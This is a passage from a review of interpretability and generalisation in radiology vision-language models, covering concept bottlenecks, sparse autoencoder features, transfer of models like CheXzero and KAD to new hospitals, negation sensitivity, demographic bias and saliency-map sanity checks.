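Radiology reports often mention devices in the same phrase as the disease. Han and colleagues also used CLEAR to build a concept bottleneck model, which scores an image on a chosen set of named concepts and predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone. One selected phrase was "Right apical pneumothorax reduced with chest tube in place". A radiologist could call this relevant to pneumothorax, but an image could match it because of the tube. The tube would then influence the diagnosis through a score labeled as pneumothorax. Researchers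 call it leakage when a concept's score carries information about something other than the concept.

The ratings assess the phrases, so they measure plausibility. Still, they revealed a real problem with one classifier. The radiologists judged every phrase relevant for eight of the 13 labels, but only 20% of the phrases relevant for enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central chest that RadPRISM also located poorly.

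### Correcting a classifier by removing phrases

Han and colleagues trained the enlarged-cardiomediastinum classifier on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 500 Stanford patients, where its AUROC was 0.727. Most of its top phrases described atelectasis, and only two described the mediastinum. In the training data, the phrases that best separated patients with the label from those without it were about atelectasis and effusion, so the classifier had apparently learned that these conditions tend to occur with an enlarged cardiomediastinum. Atelectasis is a shortcut here, even though it is a real disease, not an artefact.

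Han and colleagues then kept only the 49,167 phrases about the mediastinum and retrained the linear classifier, leaving the image encoder unchanged. The AUROC rose to 0.784, still far below the 0.896 they report for CheXzero, an earlier contrastive model, when it was used without any labelled training examples. CheXzero's AUROC fell to 0.728 when they trained a linear probe on it. Training on the Boston labels seems to have caused the problem, and filtering the phrases only partly fixed it.

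Han and colleagues ran this experiment after a peer reviewer called CLEAR's interpretability "conceptual rather than actionable". The reviewer also objected to the claim that every prediction was traceable to specific observations, writing that the link between image and phrase "reflects statistical similarity in an embedding space rather than causal or spatial traceability". The researchers agreed and changed "traceable" to "decomposable into weighted contributions". They acknowledged that the model does not verify whether a phrase corresponds to a finding at some place in the image, but maintained that the breakdown is still useful because removing the misleading phrases improved the classifier.

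The improvement after removing the atelectasis phrases is some evidence that they were related to the classifier's mistakes, since there would otherwise be little reason to expect a gain. It is better evidence than the new ranking of phrases, because the filtering left only mediastinal phrases to rank. Han and colleagues cite that ranking as confirmation that mediastinal concepts now drive the predictions.

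But the experiment compares two classifiers with different inputs, rather than changing one signal inside a fixed classifier and observing its output. Removing 87% of the phrases might help for reasons unrelated to atelectasis, such as by reducing overfitting. A useful control would keep 49,167 phrases chosen at random.

Removing the atelectasis phrases also does not necessarily remove the information about atelectasis. The remaining 49,167 phrases far outnumber the 768 numbers in the image embedding, so together their scores could preserve everything in it. Atelectasis can also pull the mediastinum to one side, so an image showing atelectasis might match a phrase about the mediastinum. The filtering probably made the shortcut harder for the classifier to learn, but not impossible. The experiment on phrases cannot answer the reviewer's point about location, because nothing in it depends on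 where in the image the signal came from.

### One phrase for osteoporosis and depression

Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) tested a CT version of the method more broadly in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*. They trained a model, ACT, on chest and abdominal scans from 38,317 patients and extracted 376,194 phrases from the accompanying reports. They then fitted linear probes for 221 diagnoses recorded in patients' medical records, using CT scans of the lung arteries, a type of scan that ACT had not trained on. The probes on ACT had an average AUROC of 0.709, compared with 0.662 for probes on CT-CLIP.

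Only 97 different phrases ranked first across the 221 diagnoses. One of them, which describes hardening and calcium deposits in the aorta and the heart's arteries, came top for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Hardened arteries are more common in older people, as are several of these diagnoses, but they are not evidence of a urinary infection. Wu and colleagues suggest that the probes may have picked up age-related vascular disease, acute lung illness or signs of earlier treatment. For some diagnoses, the top phrases described the expected findings, such as widened airways for bronchiectasis.

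The ranking is the same for every patient because it uses only the importance w · eⱼ and leaves out the similarity sⱼ. This limitation also applies to CLEAR. A phrase can rank first without helping to distinguish patients, if all their scans match it about equally well. Wu and colleagues therefore call their audit "observational and global" and write that it does not show a confounder at work in any individual patient.

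Han and colleagues also restricted the phrases for 86 diagnoses, using rules that kept relevant findings and excluded drains, catheters and stents. The average AUROC was 0.751 with the restricted lists and 0.741 with the full one. AUROC rose for 55 diagnoses and fell for 31. The average gain of 0.010 is much smaller than the 0.057 gain for enlarged cardiomediastinum, a case they had picked because something had gone wrong. The more useful result is that the phrases could be restricted with so little loss of accuracy. Some lists were short enough that they certainly removed information. The list for hypovolaemia (low blood volume) had 56 phrases, so its classifier could draw on at most 56 independent numbers, yet its AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.730.

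### Matching concepts to regions

CLEAR and ACT compare phrases with a single vector for the whole scan, while ConceptCLIP also compares concepts with parts of the image. Nie, He and colleagues (2025) trained ConceptCLIP on 23 million images and captions from scientific articles, as described in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*. Software picked out the medical terms in each caption and linked them to a standard vocabulary. SmartX Lab (2026) announced the journal version in *ConceptCLIP article published in Nature Biomedical Engineering*.

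One part of the training loss compares the whole image with its caption. The other, region-concept alignment, compares vectors for individual image regions with concepts from the caption. As with GLoRIA's local loss, nothing in the text specifies where each concept appears. Nie and colleagues attribute a 3.76% gain in zero-shot diagnosis to region-concept alignment during training, and another 1.78% to using the best-matching regions at test time.

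They also built concept bottleneck models on ConceptCLIP and found that these often matched or beat networks fine-tuned without a bottleneck. On a CT dataset for detecting lung nodules, the bottleneck model scored 5.58% higher. So forcing a diagnosis to pass through named concepts need not make it less accurate. But the leakage problem remains, because good accuracy does not show that each score measures the concept it is named after.

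To show where ConceptCLIP locates concepts, Nie and colleagues present heatmaps for selected images. The model's diagnoses improve after region-concept alignment, but this is at most indirect evidence that it matches concepts to the right regions. ConceptCLIP is also only a partial test of learning from reports, because its captions come from journals and its images include microscope slides and diagrams.

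### Breaking an embedding into features

All these methods start with a list of words, whereas a sparse autoencoder first finds features in the embedding, and words are matched to them afterwards. It is based on the idea that a network can store more concepts than its embedding has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

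Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, give the basic form. The autoencoder turns an embedding *x* into a much longer list of feature activations *h*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

h = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)

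The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each embedding from few features. A larger λ makes it use fewer. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the embedding.

The penalty on activity can merge concepts that often occur together. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, with pneumothorax along (1, 0) and a chest tube along (0, 1), so a patient with both has the embedding (1, 1). Two separate features, each with an activation of 1, rebuild it exactly with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them also rebuilds it exactly, with an activation of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. If most pneumothorax patients have a tube, training may therefore produce a combined feature, and the label "pneumothorax" would fit it quite well.

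Abdulaal and colleagues used a modified version of this method in SAE-Rad, a system that writes reports. They trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on RAD-DINO's whole-image vectors. A language model wrote a description of each feature based on the reports of the images that activated it most. For a new X-ray, a language model combined the descriptions of the active features into a report. Some features corresponded to pacemakers, curvature of the spine and pleural effusions on one side. SAE-Rad's F1 score, averaged over 14 labels, was 34.3, compared with 22.5 for the generative vision-language model CheXagent and 41.6 for MAIRA-2.

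RAD-DINO learned these features from images without text, but a language model named them using reports, so the names miss what the reports omit. If a feature responds to tubes, and the reports for the images that activate it most all mention a pneumothorax, the language model may well describe it as a pneumothorax feature.

Abdulaal and colleagues call their system "verifiably faithful" to the image encoder. This is partly justified, because the descriptions come from features active in the encoder's output, whereas a fine-tuned language model could write a plausible sentence with little basis in the image. But the system is faithful only if the descriptions are correct and a second language model combines them without adding errors.

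### Features inside a report-writing model

A larger study of MAIRA-2 scored nearly all the features it found, which gives a better idea of how many have clear descriptions. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of MAIRA-2's language model. GPT-4o read examples that did and did not activate a feature and described the difference. It then used only that description to predict which of up to 200 new examples would activate the feature.

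Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75 on this test, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level Bouzid and colleagues give for guessing. The clearest features included one for chest tube placement or removal (0.96) and one for a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89). Another tracked the word "however" (0.93). A low score may reflect a poor description of the feature, so the model could have more interpretable features than this test found.

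Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o only text because they doubted its ability to interpret X-rays. Its descriptions therefore cannot show whether a feature responds to fluid in the image or to the word "effusion" in the patient's earlier report, since MAIRA-2 can take both as input.

Bouzid and colleagues tested whether the model uses these features by steering it. As MAIRA-2 wrote reports for 7,906 examinations, they added a feature's direction, multiplied by 10, to the model's internal vectors at every position in the text. A language model then compared each report with its unsteered version and scored the intended and unintended changes.

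Steering caused more unintended changes than intended ones. Even with the best feature, steering made the intended change and no others in only 11.3% of reports. About 35% of reports did not change at all. In one example, the pleural effusion feature replaced "No pleural effusion" with a small left effusion, as intended, but also changed the description of an opacity at the base of the left lung. A feature described as "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" had an F1 of 0.86. Steering one report with it added a small pneumothorax and a second effusion, but no mention of a telephone call. Radiologists phone colleagues about urgent findings, so the feature may have tracked the kind of case that prompts a call.

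An accurate description of when a feature is active is therefore a poor guide to what the feature does. Failed steering doesn't prove that MAIRA-2 ignores these features in normal use, because adding a strong signal at every position is a crude intervention. Successful steering shows that a feature can change a report, but not whether it shaped the original one.

### Are reports needed for such features to form?

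In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues looked for describable features in two models that had not been trained on radiology reports. The models were DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder trained only on images, and BiomedParse, a biomedical model that outlines the structure named in a short text prompt. Wesp and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on both models' embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI slices.

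The researchers selected the 100 features in each model whose most activating images showed the most consistent sets of organs. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, described each feature from five of these images and their accompanying data, such as scan type and body part. In a separate run, MedGemma was given the same images and had to pick the right description from five. It picked correctly for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with about 20 expected for each model from guessing.

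A model evidently does not need to learn from reports to develop features that match terms for scan types and normal anatomy. This agrees with SAE-Rad's results on RAD-DINO, which also cover disease. Naming the features still required text, but that can happen after the image encoder is trained.

The result does not show that image-only training is better. With 100 features per model, the 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. DINOv3's autoencoder also used fewer active features per image than BiomedParse's, and Wesp and colleagues found that sparser settings tended to give more coherent features. Finally, BiomedParse was not trained on reports, so the comparison does not test the kind of text supervision considered here.

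The task was also fairly easy because the scans showed normal anatomy and the wrong descriptions came from other features chosen at random. Telling an abdominal CT from a head MRI is much easier than telling a small effusion from atelectasis. MedGemma both wrote and judged the descriptions, with no check by radiologists.

Wesp and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights, a control that many such studies lack. These autoencoders rebuilt up to 91.5% of the variation in the embeddings, close to the 94.1% for the trained model. But their features identified anatomy with an AUROC of at most 0.651, compared with 0.907 for the trained model's full embeddings. An autoencoder can thus reconstruct embeddings well without finding anything meaningful in them. The researchers did not run the naming test on the random model, so it is unclear how much of the 83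 or 70 reflects easy choices.

One could test the value of reports directly by applying the same autoencoder to two encoders that differ only in whether they trained on reports, such as the pair Laguna and colleagues built, and comparing their features for disease.

### From features to pixels

None of these features is tied to a location in the scan. CLEAR, ACT and SAE-Rad use one vector for the whole scan, and Bouzid and colleagues kept only the last of the 1,369 vectors that MAIRA-2 produces for each image.

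Wu and colleagues tested the link to the image more directly by comparing ACT's phrase scores with the volume of disease that annotators had outlined in 313 CT scans. The correlation was 0.58 for consolidation and 0.52 for thickening of the walls between the lung's small compartments. Positive correlations are expected if the model responds to the diseased tissue, but patients with more consolidation are also sicker and may have more tubes and fluid, which could also raise the score. The correlation was only 0.17 for lung nodules, but even a small nodule can matter a great deal, so its score need not follow its size.

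Abdulaal and colleagues trained an image generator to reconstruct X-rays from RAD-DINO's embeddings, then changed a single feature and generated the image again. Removing the pacemaker feature erased the pacemaker, and the difference between the two images gave a rough outline of it. Changing the feature for an enlarged heart changed the size of the heart.

They illustrate the method with only these two features, each a large or distinct object. The method shows what the generator associates with a feature, which may differ from the pixels that activated the feature in the original X-ray. Even so, it could reveal a merged feature that a written description would miss. If adding a "pneumothorax" feature to a healthy chest also drew a chest tube, the feature's name would be wrong or at least incomplete.

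## Does training on reports carry over to new hospitals, findings and scan types?

A "pneumothorax" feature that a model learned in Boston is useful elsewhere only if it still responds to collapsed lungs when the scanners, patients and reporting habits change. Researchers call this generalisation, but they use the word for at least four things:

- **A new hospital:** the model works on images from a place that supplied no training data.
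- **A finding without labels:** the model detects a disease for which it had no labelled examples.
- **A new task:** a model trained to match images with reports does something else, such as answering questions.
- **A new kind of scan:** a model trained on CT works on MRI.

Success at one says little about the others.

### CheXzero and KAD

The best-known early test used CheXzero, which Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*. They started from CLIP's weights and trained the model to match MIMIC-CXR images with the impression sections of the accompanying reports. They count 377,110 pairs, one for every image in the collection. But they also describe keeping only a frontal view when an examination had several images, which would leave fewer pairs.

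CheXzero detects findings by zero-shot classification, with paired prompts such as "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis". It averages the probabilities from ten versions of the model, saved at different points in training.

Tiu and colleagues compared CheXzero with three radiologists on five findings in 500 Stanford X-rays. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well yes-or-no answers agree with the reference, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. CheXzero averaged 0.523 and the radiologists 0.530, a difference well within the margin of error. The best single version of the model scored 0.473.

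The researchers had used labelled Stanford images to choose the ten versions of CheXzero and set a cut-off for each finding, so Stanford was not an entirely new hospital for the model. PadChest, from a hospital in Spain, is a better test of carry-over to a new hospital. On 39,053 PadChest images annotated by doctors, CheXzero's AUROC was at least 0.9 for 6 of 57 findings and at least 0.7 for 38. CheXNet, a classifier trained on PadChest labels, did worse than CheXzero on three of eight findings but much better on pneumothorax (0.873 against 0.766).

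Tiu and colleagues speculate that the varied language in reports helps the model perform well at a new hospital. They did not test an image-only model on PadChest, so their results cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the images.

In *Knowledge-enhanced visual-language pre-training on chest radiology images*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) added medical knowledge to their model, KAD, by first training its text encoder on a large medical database. This training gave similar embeddings to related concepts, and to terms and their definitions. They then used software to reduce each MIMIC-CXR report to the findings and anatomy it mentioned. Finally, they trained a network that takes the name of a disease, uses cross-attention to gather information from the image, and outputs the probability that the disease is present.

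On ChestX-ray14, removing the network that queries the image lowered the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.672, while removing the training on the medical database lowered it only to 0.752.

Zhang and colleagues tested KAD on four outside collections. On PadChest, its AUROC was at least 0.7 for 111 of 177 findings that its query network had not been trained on. This proportion is not comparable with CheXzero's 38 of 57, because that count excluded findings with 50 or fewer images.

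On the Stanford images, KAD's MCC was significantly above the three radiologists' average for three of the five findings: atelectasis, oedema and pleural effusion. The result for effusion is doubtful. KAD scored 0.702, and the radiologists' figure of 0.548 comes from a table in the CheXzero paper that gives the same score for atelectasis. That table also gives the radiologists' overall average as 0.530, which would require an effusion score of about 0.67. This is inside KAD's confidence interval of 0.653 to 0.751, so KAD clearly outperformed the radiologists on at most two findings.

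### Newer chest X-ray models

Later models have overtaken both. CARZero raised the AUROC on ChestX-ray14 to 0.810. On VinDr-CXR, a dataset from Vietnam, linear probes did much better with RAD-DINO, which learned from images alone, than with CheXzero. Features can therefore carry over to a new hospital without training on reports.

The broadest recent model is CheXOne, which Zhang, Langlotz and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*. This generative vision-language model writes out its reasoning before answering. Its 14.7 million training samples come from 30 public datasets and cover 36 tasks, including answering questions, writing reports and drawing boxes, so its supervision goes well beyond reports.

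CheXOne correctly answered 94.7% of multiple-choice questions about whether a finding was present, compared with 60.3% for ChestX-Reasoner, an earlier reasoning model. The researchers did not test CheXzero or KAD, and multiple-choice accuracy cannot be converted into an AUROC.

Zhang and colleagues also tested CheXOne on rare diseases that had not appeared in its training questions. Its accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 76.8% for CheXagent. But the images came from MIMIC-CXR, which was part of the training data, and the researchers acknowledge that the training reports may have mentioned the diseases. The test therefore mainly measures performance on a new task, answering questions about diseases that may have appeared only in the training reports. The relevant test for a new hospital is report writing on IU Xray, a collection left out of training, and the researchers describe strong performance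 there too.

### Testing CT models away from home

Yamamoto and Kikuchi (2026) trained TotalFM, a CT model, on one organ at a time. They used software to outline the organs in about 140,000 Japanese CT series, and a language model to match report sentences to organs. Contrastive training then compared each cropped organ with its sentence. If a report did not mention an organ, they sometimes added a sentence such as "No significant abnormality is observed in the liver", which treats the omission as a normal finding.

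TotalFM was tested at a hospital that had supplied no training data. For each organ, the model had to choose between a sentence describing an abnormality and one describing a normal organ. Over the six organs that both TotalFM and CT-CLIP could handle, TotalFM's average F1 was 0.708 and CT-CLIP's was 0.515. Over the 14 organs TotalFM shared with Merlin, TotalFM scored 0.692 and Merlin 0.650.

These scores are modest, since half the test cases were abnormal and a model that always chose the abnormal sentence would have an F1 of 0.667. The comparison also favoured TotalFM, which received cropped organs and Japanese sentences, some in the same template as its training sentences, while the other models received whole scans and machine-translated English. In a separate test on individual findings, TotalFM beat Merlin on 25 of 30 findings at the Japanese hospital. On Merlin's own American test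 set, the two were roughly level, and Merlin tended to do better on the lungs and aorta.

OKA-CT shows more clearly how a model performs at a new hospital. In *Learning Anatomy-Grounded CT Vision-Language Representations with Organ-Hierarchical Report Knowledge*, You, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted from the reports whether each organ was abnormal, along with the disease, its location and its severity. They trained the image encoder to predict these, then froze it and aligned it with the report text. The loss treated two patients as a partial match when their reports described similar findings in the same organ.

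| Model | AUROC on CT-RATE (Istanbul) | AUROC on RAD-ChestCT (Duke University) |
|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP | 0.731 | 0.629 |
| fVLM | 0.778 | 0.680 |
| OKA-CT | 0.849 | 0.722 |
| GreenRFM | 0.848 | 0.780 |

All these models did worse at Duke, whose scans none of them had trained on. *GreenRFM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn reports into labels and trains both encoders on those labels before aligning them with each other. It matched OKA-CT in Istanbul but scored nearly 6 points higher at Duke, so a model's score at its own hospital is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere.

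### Why accuracy falls between hospitals

You et al. suggest that differences in the data and labels, along with poor calibration, may explain the smaller gain at Duke. Poor calibration cannot explain the lower AUROC. If every score for a finding rose or fell by the same amount at a new hospital, the ranking of patients would not change, so the AUROC would not change either.

Labels can differ greatly between hospitals. Li and colleagues asked Chinese radiologists to reread CT-RATE scans labelled as showing a hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. The radiologists considered only 33.9% of these worth reporting under their own hospital's practice. Hospitals also use different words. CT-RATE reports may say "mosaic attenuation pattern" where the Chinese reports describe patchy differences in lung density.

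Such a disagreement lowers the AUROC more when the finding is common. Suppose a model detects every hernia by the original standard and gives them all the same high score, but the new hospital counts only a third of them. The AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.97 if 10% of patients have a hernia by the original standard, and to 0.80 if half do. For a rare finding, a stricter standard mostly turns correct detections into false alarms, which hardly affects the AUROC.

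Li and colleagues then adapted a GreenRFM model, trained on Merlin's abdominal scans, to a hospital in Anhui, China, in steps:

| Adaptation to the Chinese hospital | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.705 |
| Adjust the scale and offset of the encoder's internal signals | 0.714 |
| Keep the encoder fixed and train a linear classifier on local labels | 0.768 |
| Combine the two | 0.786 |
| Train a new model on local data only | 0.804 |
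| Retrain the whole model on local data | 0.821 |

The first adjustment, which mainly corrects for differences in scanners and protocols, helped little. The linear classifier helped much more with the same encoder, so the embedding already contained much of the information needed. Li and colleagues attribute the gain mostly to local diagnostic standards and the frequency of each disease.

Some of that gain might have occurred without a change of hospital, because classifiers trained on labels often beat text prompts. On CT-RATE itself, OKA-CT's classifier trained on labels reached 0.875 before the encoder was aligned with text, while text prompts reached 0.849 after alignment. Once the hospital had enough data to train its own model, starting from the American model added only 0.017.

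### From CT to MRI

There is much less evidence about new types of scan. Li and colleagues used GreenRFM's training method on MRI scans of knees and spines, and the resulting models beat an ordinary contrastive model by 6 and 10 points of AUROC. But they trained these models from scratch on MRI, so the results show that the method carries over to MRI but don't show whether anything learned from CT would.

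In a smaller experiment, the researchers took a model trained on abdominal CT and fine-tuned it on liver MRI to predict whether a cancer had invaded small blood vessels. With clinical data added as text, its AUROC was 0.711, compared with 0.594 for a model trained from scratch. The experiment included only 190 patients, and the confidence interval around 0.711 runs from 0.591 to 0.835, so the benefit could be close to zero.

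### Sensitivity to wording

A model that takes text prompts can also make mistakes because of how the prompt is written. In a test described in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026), MedGemma answered 56% of pneumonia questions correctly when "Pneumonia" was listed before "No Pneumonia", and 75% when the order was reversed. Such a large change makes it hard to say how well the model recognises pneumonia.

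Contrastive models can also be sensitive to how prompts are phrased, as CARZero's results showed. If researchers try several prompts and publish the best result, they overstate how well the model would do for someone who had no labelled images for choosing a prompt. *Jolia* (2026), which introduces another CT model, avoids this by averaging the similarities over several wordings. Some models are fairly stable. GreenRFM's AUROC on CT-RATE never fell below 0.825 across five prompt templates.

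Negation is a more specific weakness. Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, wrote pairs of multiple-choice questions about X-rays that differed only in whether they described a healthy feature with a negation, such as "No pneumonia is seen", or without one, such as "Aerated alveoli are seen". Seven medical contrastive models all did worse with the negated wording.

Abbasi and colleagues point out that negated captions are scarce in contrastive training data. This is true of general image captions but not of radiology reports. In CheXpert Plus, reports rule out pneumothorax about three times as often as they affirm it. A better explanation for report-trained models' trouble with negation might be that "no pneumothorax" appears in so many reports that it does little to help a model match an image to its report.

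Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, found that a CheXagent encoder often retrieved images with effusions when prompted for images without them. Training it on opposed pairs, such as "effusion" and "no effusion", raised its accuracy on negated prompts by nearly 15% and lowered it slightly on positive ones. They used only 70 test images, but Abbasi and colleagues had a similar result on a larger scale, using training to cut the gap between affirmative and negated questions from 15.4 to 2.8 percentage points for the general-purpose CLIP model. CheXOne, which was trained on millions of questions, scored 98.8% on questions about absent findings. These results suggest that suitable training can largely fix the problem with negation.

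### Rare findings and unusual anatomy

CheXzero's AUROC was below 0.7 for a third of the PadChest findings it was tested on, and KAD's was below 0.7 for 66 of 177. Newer CT results are better. GreenRFM averaged about 0.90 on 15 rare findings outside its 18 training labels, compared with 0.77 for a contrastive model with the same architecture and data. However, it scored higher on only 11 of the 15.

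Atypical anatomy remains difficult for vision-language models. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested nine alternative prompting methods on 100 typical and 100 atypical images. None closed the performance gap between the two groups, so the problem was not just poor phrasing.

### Patients whose disease the models miss

Average performance can also hide differences between groups of patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero on five image collections from three countries. The model wrongly classed women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than other patients, and the rate was even higher for Black women. On Stanford images, these gaps were larger than the gaps in radiologists' readings. KAD showed a similar pattern.

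They also examined 48 PadChest findings that CheXzero detected reasonably well. For 31 of these findings, the share of cases missed differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women. The largest such difference was 24 points, for multiple nodules. For 45 findings, the share missed differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the extreme results probably reflect small groups. The difference between the age groups was 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, which appeared in only 163 images.

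A linear classifier could predict a patient's age group and sex from CheXzero's embeddings with AUROCs above 0.9, and whether a patient was Black with an AUROC of 0.78. Radiologists did little better than chance at identifying race. The classifier's results don't show that CheXzero uses this information to detect disease. The gaps in detection between groups may instead arise because the model applies the same cut-off score to everyone. If younger patients tend to have milder disease, their scores will be lower and the model will miss more of them.

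Any fairness advantage CheXzero had did not carry over to new hospitals, although learning without labels might be expected to avoid some of the bias in labels. Yang and colleagues compared it with a classifier trained on labels that was about equally accurate. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital, but generally larger gaps at other hospitals.

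General-purpose models have a related problem, in that their accuracy can vary with the patient's stated race and sex. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases with different combinations of race and sex. Basic prompts produced ten significant differences in accuracy between groups, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced none.

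### "Zero-shot" does not mean unseen

For a model trained on reports, "zero-shot" usually means that nobody supplied a separate label for the disease, not that the disease was absent from the training data. CheXzero had no label for pleural effusion, but it trained on many reports that used the term. Tiu and colleagues say that the method cannot be expected to detect a disease that the reports never mention, and may fail if the reports describe it in other terms.

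OKA-CT's "zero-shot" results fit the usual meaning of the term less well, because its image encoder was first trained on CT-RATE's disease labels. Without that training, its AUROC on CT-RATE was 0.768 instead of 0.849.

| Test | New hospital? | Training labels for the findings? | Could training reports mention them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXzero on PadChest | Yes | No | Yes |
| KAD on 177 PadChest findings | Yes | Not as disease queries | Yes |
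| CheXOne on rare diseases | No | Not as questions | Yes |
| OKA-CT on RAD-ChestCT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GreenRFM on 15 rare findings | No | No | Yes |

A stricter test would be to remove every report that mentions a chosen disease or its synonyms, retrain the model, and check whether it can still detect that disease. If it could, it would have to be relying on related findings or on general medical knowledge in its text encoder. None of the tests in the table does this.

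### Shortcuts can transfer too

Good results at a new hospital help rule out reliance on cues specific to one hospital, such as its position markers. They don't prove that a model has learned the disease, because many shortcuts come from medical practices that hospitals share.

Testing a model at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut is less reliable there. Suppose that at two hospitals, 80% of patients with a pneumothorax have a chest tube, as do 10% of other patients. A model that detects only tubes will have an AUROC of 0.85 at both, even though it cannot recognise a collapsed lung. At a third hospital, where only 20% of the pneumothorax patients have a tube, its AUROC will fall to 0.55. A similar drop in reliability probably exposed a shortcut in CLEAR's classifier for enlarged cardiomediastinum, which had learned to rely on atelectasis in Boston and was then tested at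 Stanford.

Yang and colleagues found gaps between patient groups in CheXzero's results in Boston and again at outside hospitals, which shows that undesirable behaviour can carry over along with useful skills. A fall in accuracy at a new hospital also doesn't prove that a model was using a shortcut. If the hospital defined a hernia more strictly, a model's score would fall even if it relied on exactly the right region of the image.

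You et al. hid small squares of a CT scan and measured how far OKA-CT's disease score dropped. In their example cases, hiding parts of the organ associated with the disease affected OKA-CT more than CT-CLIP. This is better evidence about which regions a model uses than any transfer score, but it comes from selected cases, and an organ is a much larger target than a lesion.

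## Do heatmaps show what drives the answer?

You et al. hid squares of a CT scan to find out which regions OKA-CT's disease score depended on, and the same procedure can test a heatmap. If a heatmap is faithful, hiding its hottest regions should change the output more than hiding other regions of the same size. Suppose a model correctly reports a pleural effusion and its heatmap is hottest at the base of the left lung. If the answer stays the same when that area is hidden but changes when the top of the image is hidden, the heatmap is wrong about what the model relied on, even if it matches the radiologist's outline.

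Hiding one patch of an image at a time produces an occlusion map. In a deletion test, researchers hide more and more patches, starting with the hottest, and plot the model's confidence. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the hottest patches first, so confidence should rise quickly. The area under the curve summarises each test, and should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

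### Changing the model or the words

An older check changes the model instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the heatmaps. A heatmap that reflects what a model has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive part of the gradient as it passes back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

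A second check used classifiers trained on randomly shuffled labels. If a heatmap method produces the same map for a model trained on real diagnoses and one trained on shuffled diagnoses, the map cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

The failing maps still looked convincing. Adebayo and colleagues found that they resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without any training. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would outline the heart, and a reader could easily take this outline as a sign that the model had assessed the heart's size.

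These results depend partly on the test images. When a picture contains a single object on a plain background, many methods highlight the object whatever the model has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested models trained to recognise either the digit or the shape in pictures containing both. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of an untrained network. So failing the original check does not prove a method useless, and passing it proves little because a map can change completely with the weights and still highlight regions that have no effect on the output.

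Models that take text allow a similar check on the words. McInerney and colleagues changed sentences such as "Small right pleural effusion is stable" to say "left", which should move GLoRIA's attention to the other lung. They measured the chance that a random pixel inside the boxes for the original sentence received more attention than a random pixel outside. This was 0.65 for sentences about one lung. Swapping the sides should have lowered it sharply, but it hardly changed, even when they substituted a sentence from another patient's report. It fell clearly only when they replaced the boxes with random ones, so the maps depended on the image but barely on the text.

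This measure is crude because the boxes often enclose a whole lung, but it can detect a shift from one lung to the other. A radiologist who rated 50 examples on five-point scales gave GLoRIA's maps an average of 3.1 for covering the relevant region, 1.8 for precision and 1.7 for intuitiveness.

Even so, GLoRIA as a whole may still use the word "left". Given an image and two sentences, it picked the right sentence 70% of the time using its whole-image vectors, but only 55% of the time using the local vectors that produce the heatmap, where guessing would give 50%. Most of its ability to match text to images therefore came from a part of the model that the heatmap does not show.

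McInerney and colleagues also retrained GLoRIA and tried to improve its heatmaps. Fine-tuning on 30 annotated examples raised the pixel score from 0.56 to 0.64 and made the attention more responsive to swaps of left and right. But the model became slightly worse at picking the correct sentence, so better matching does not explain the improved heatmaps.

### Hiding an X-ray one patch at a time

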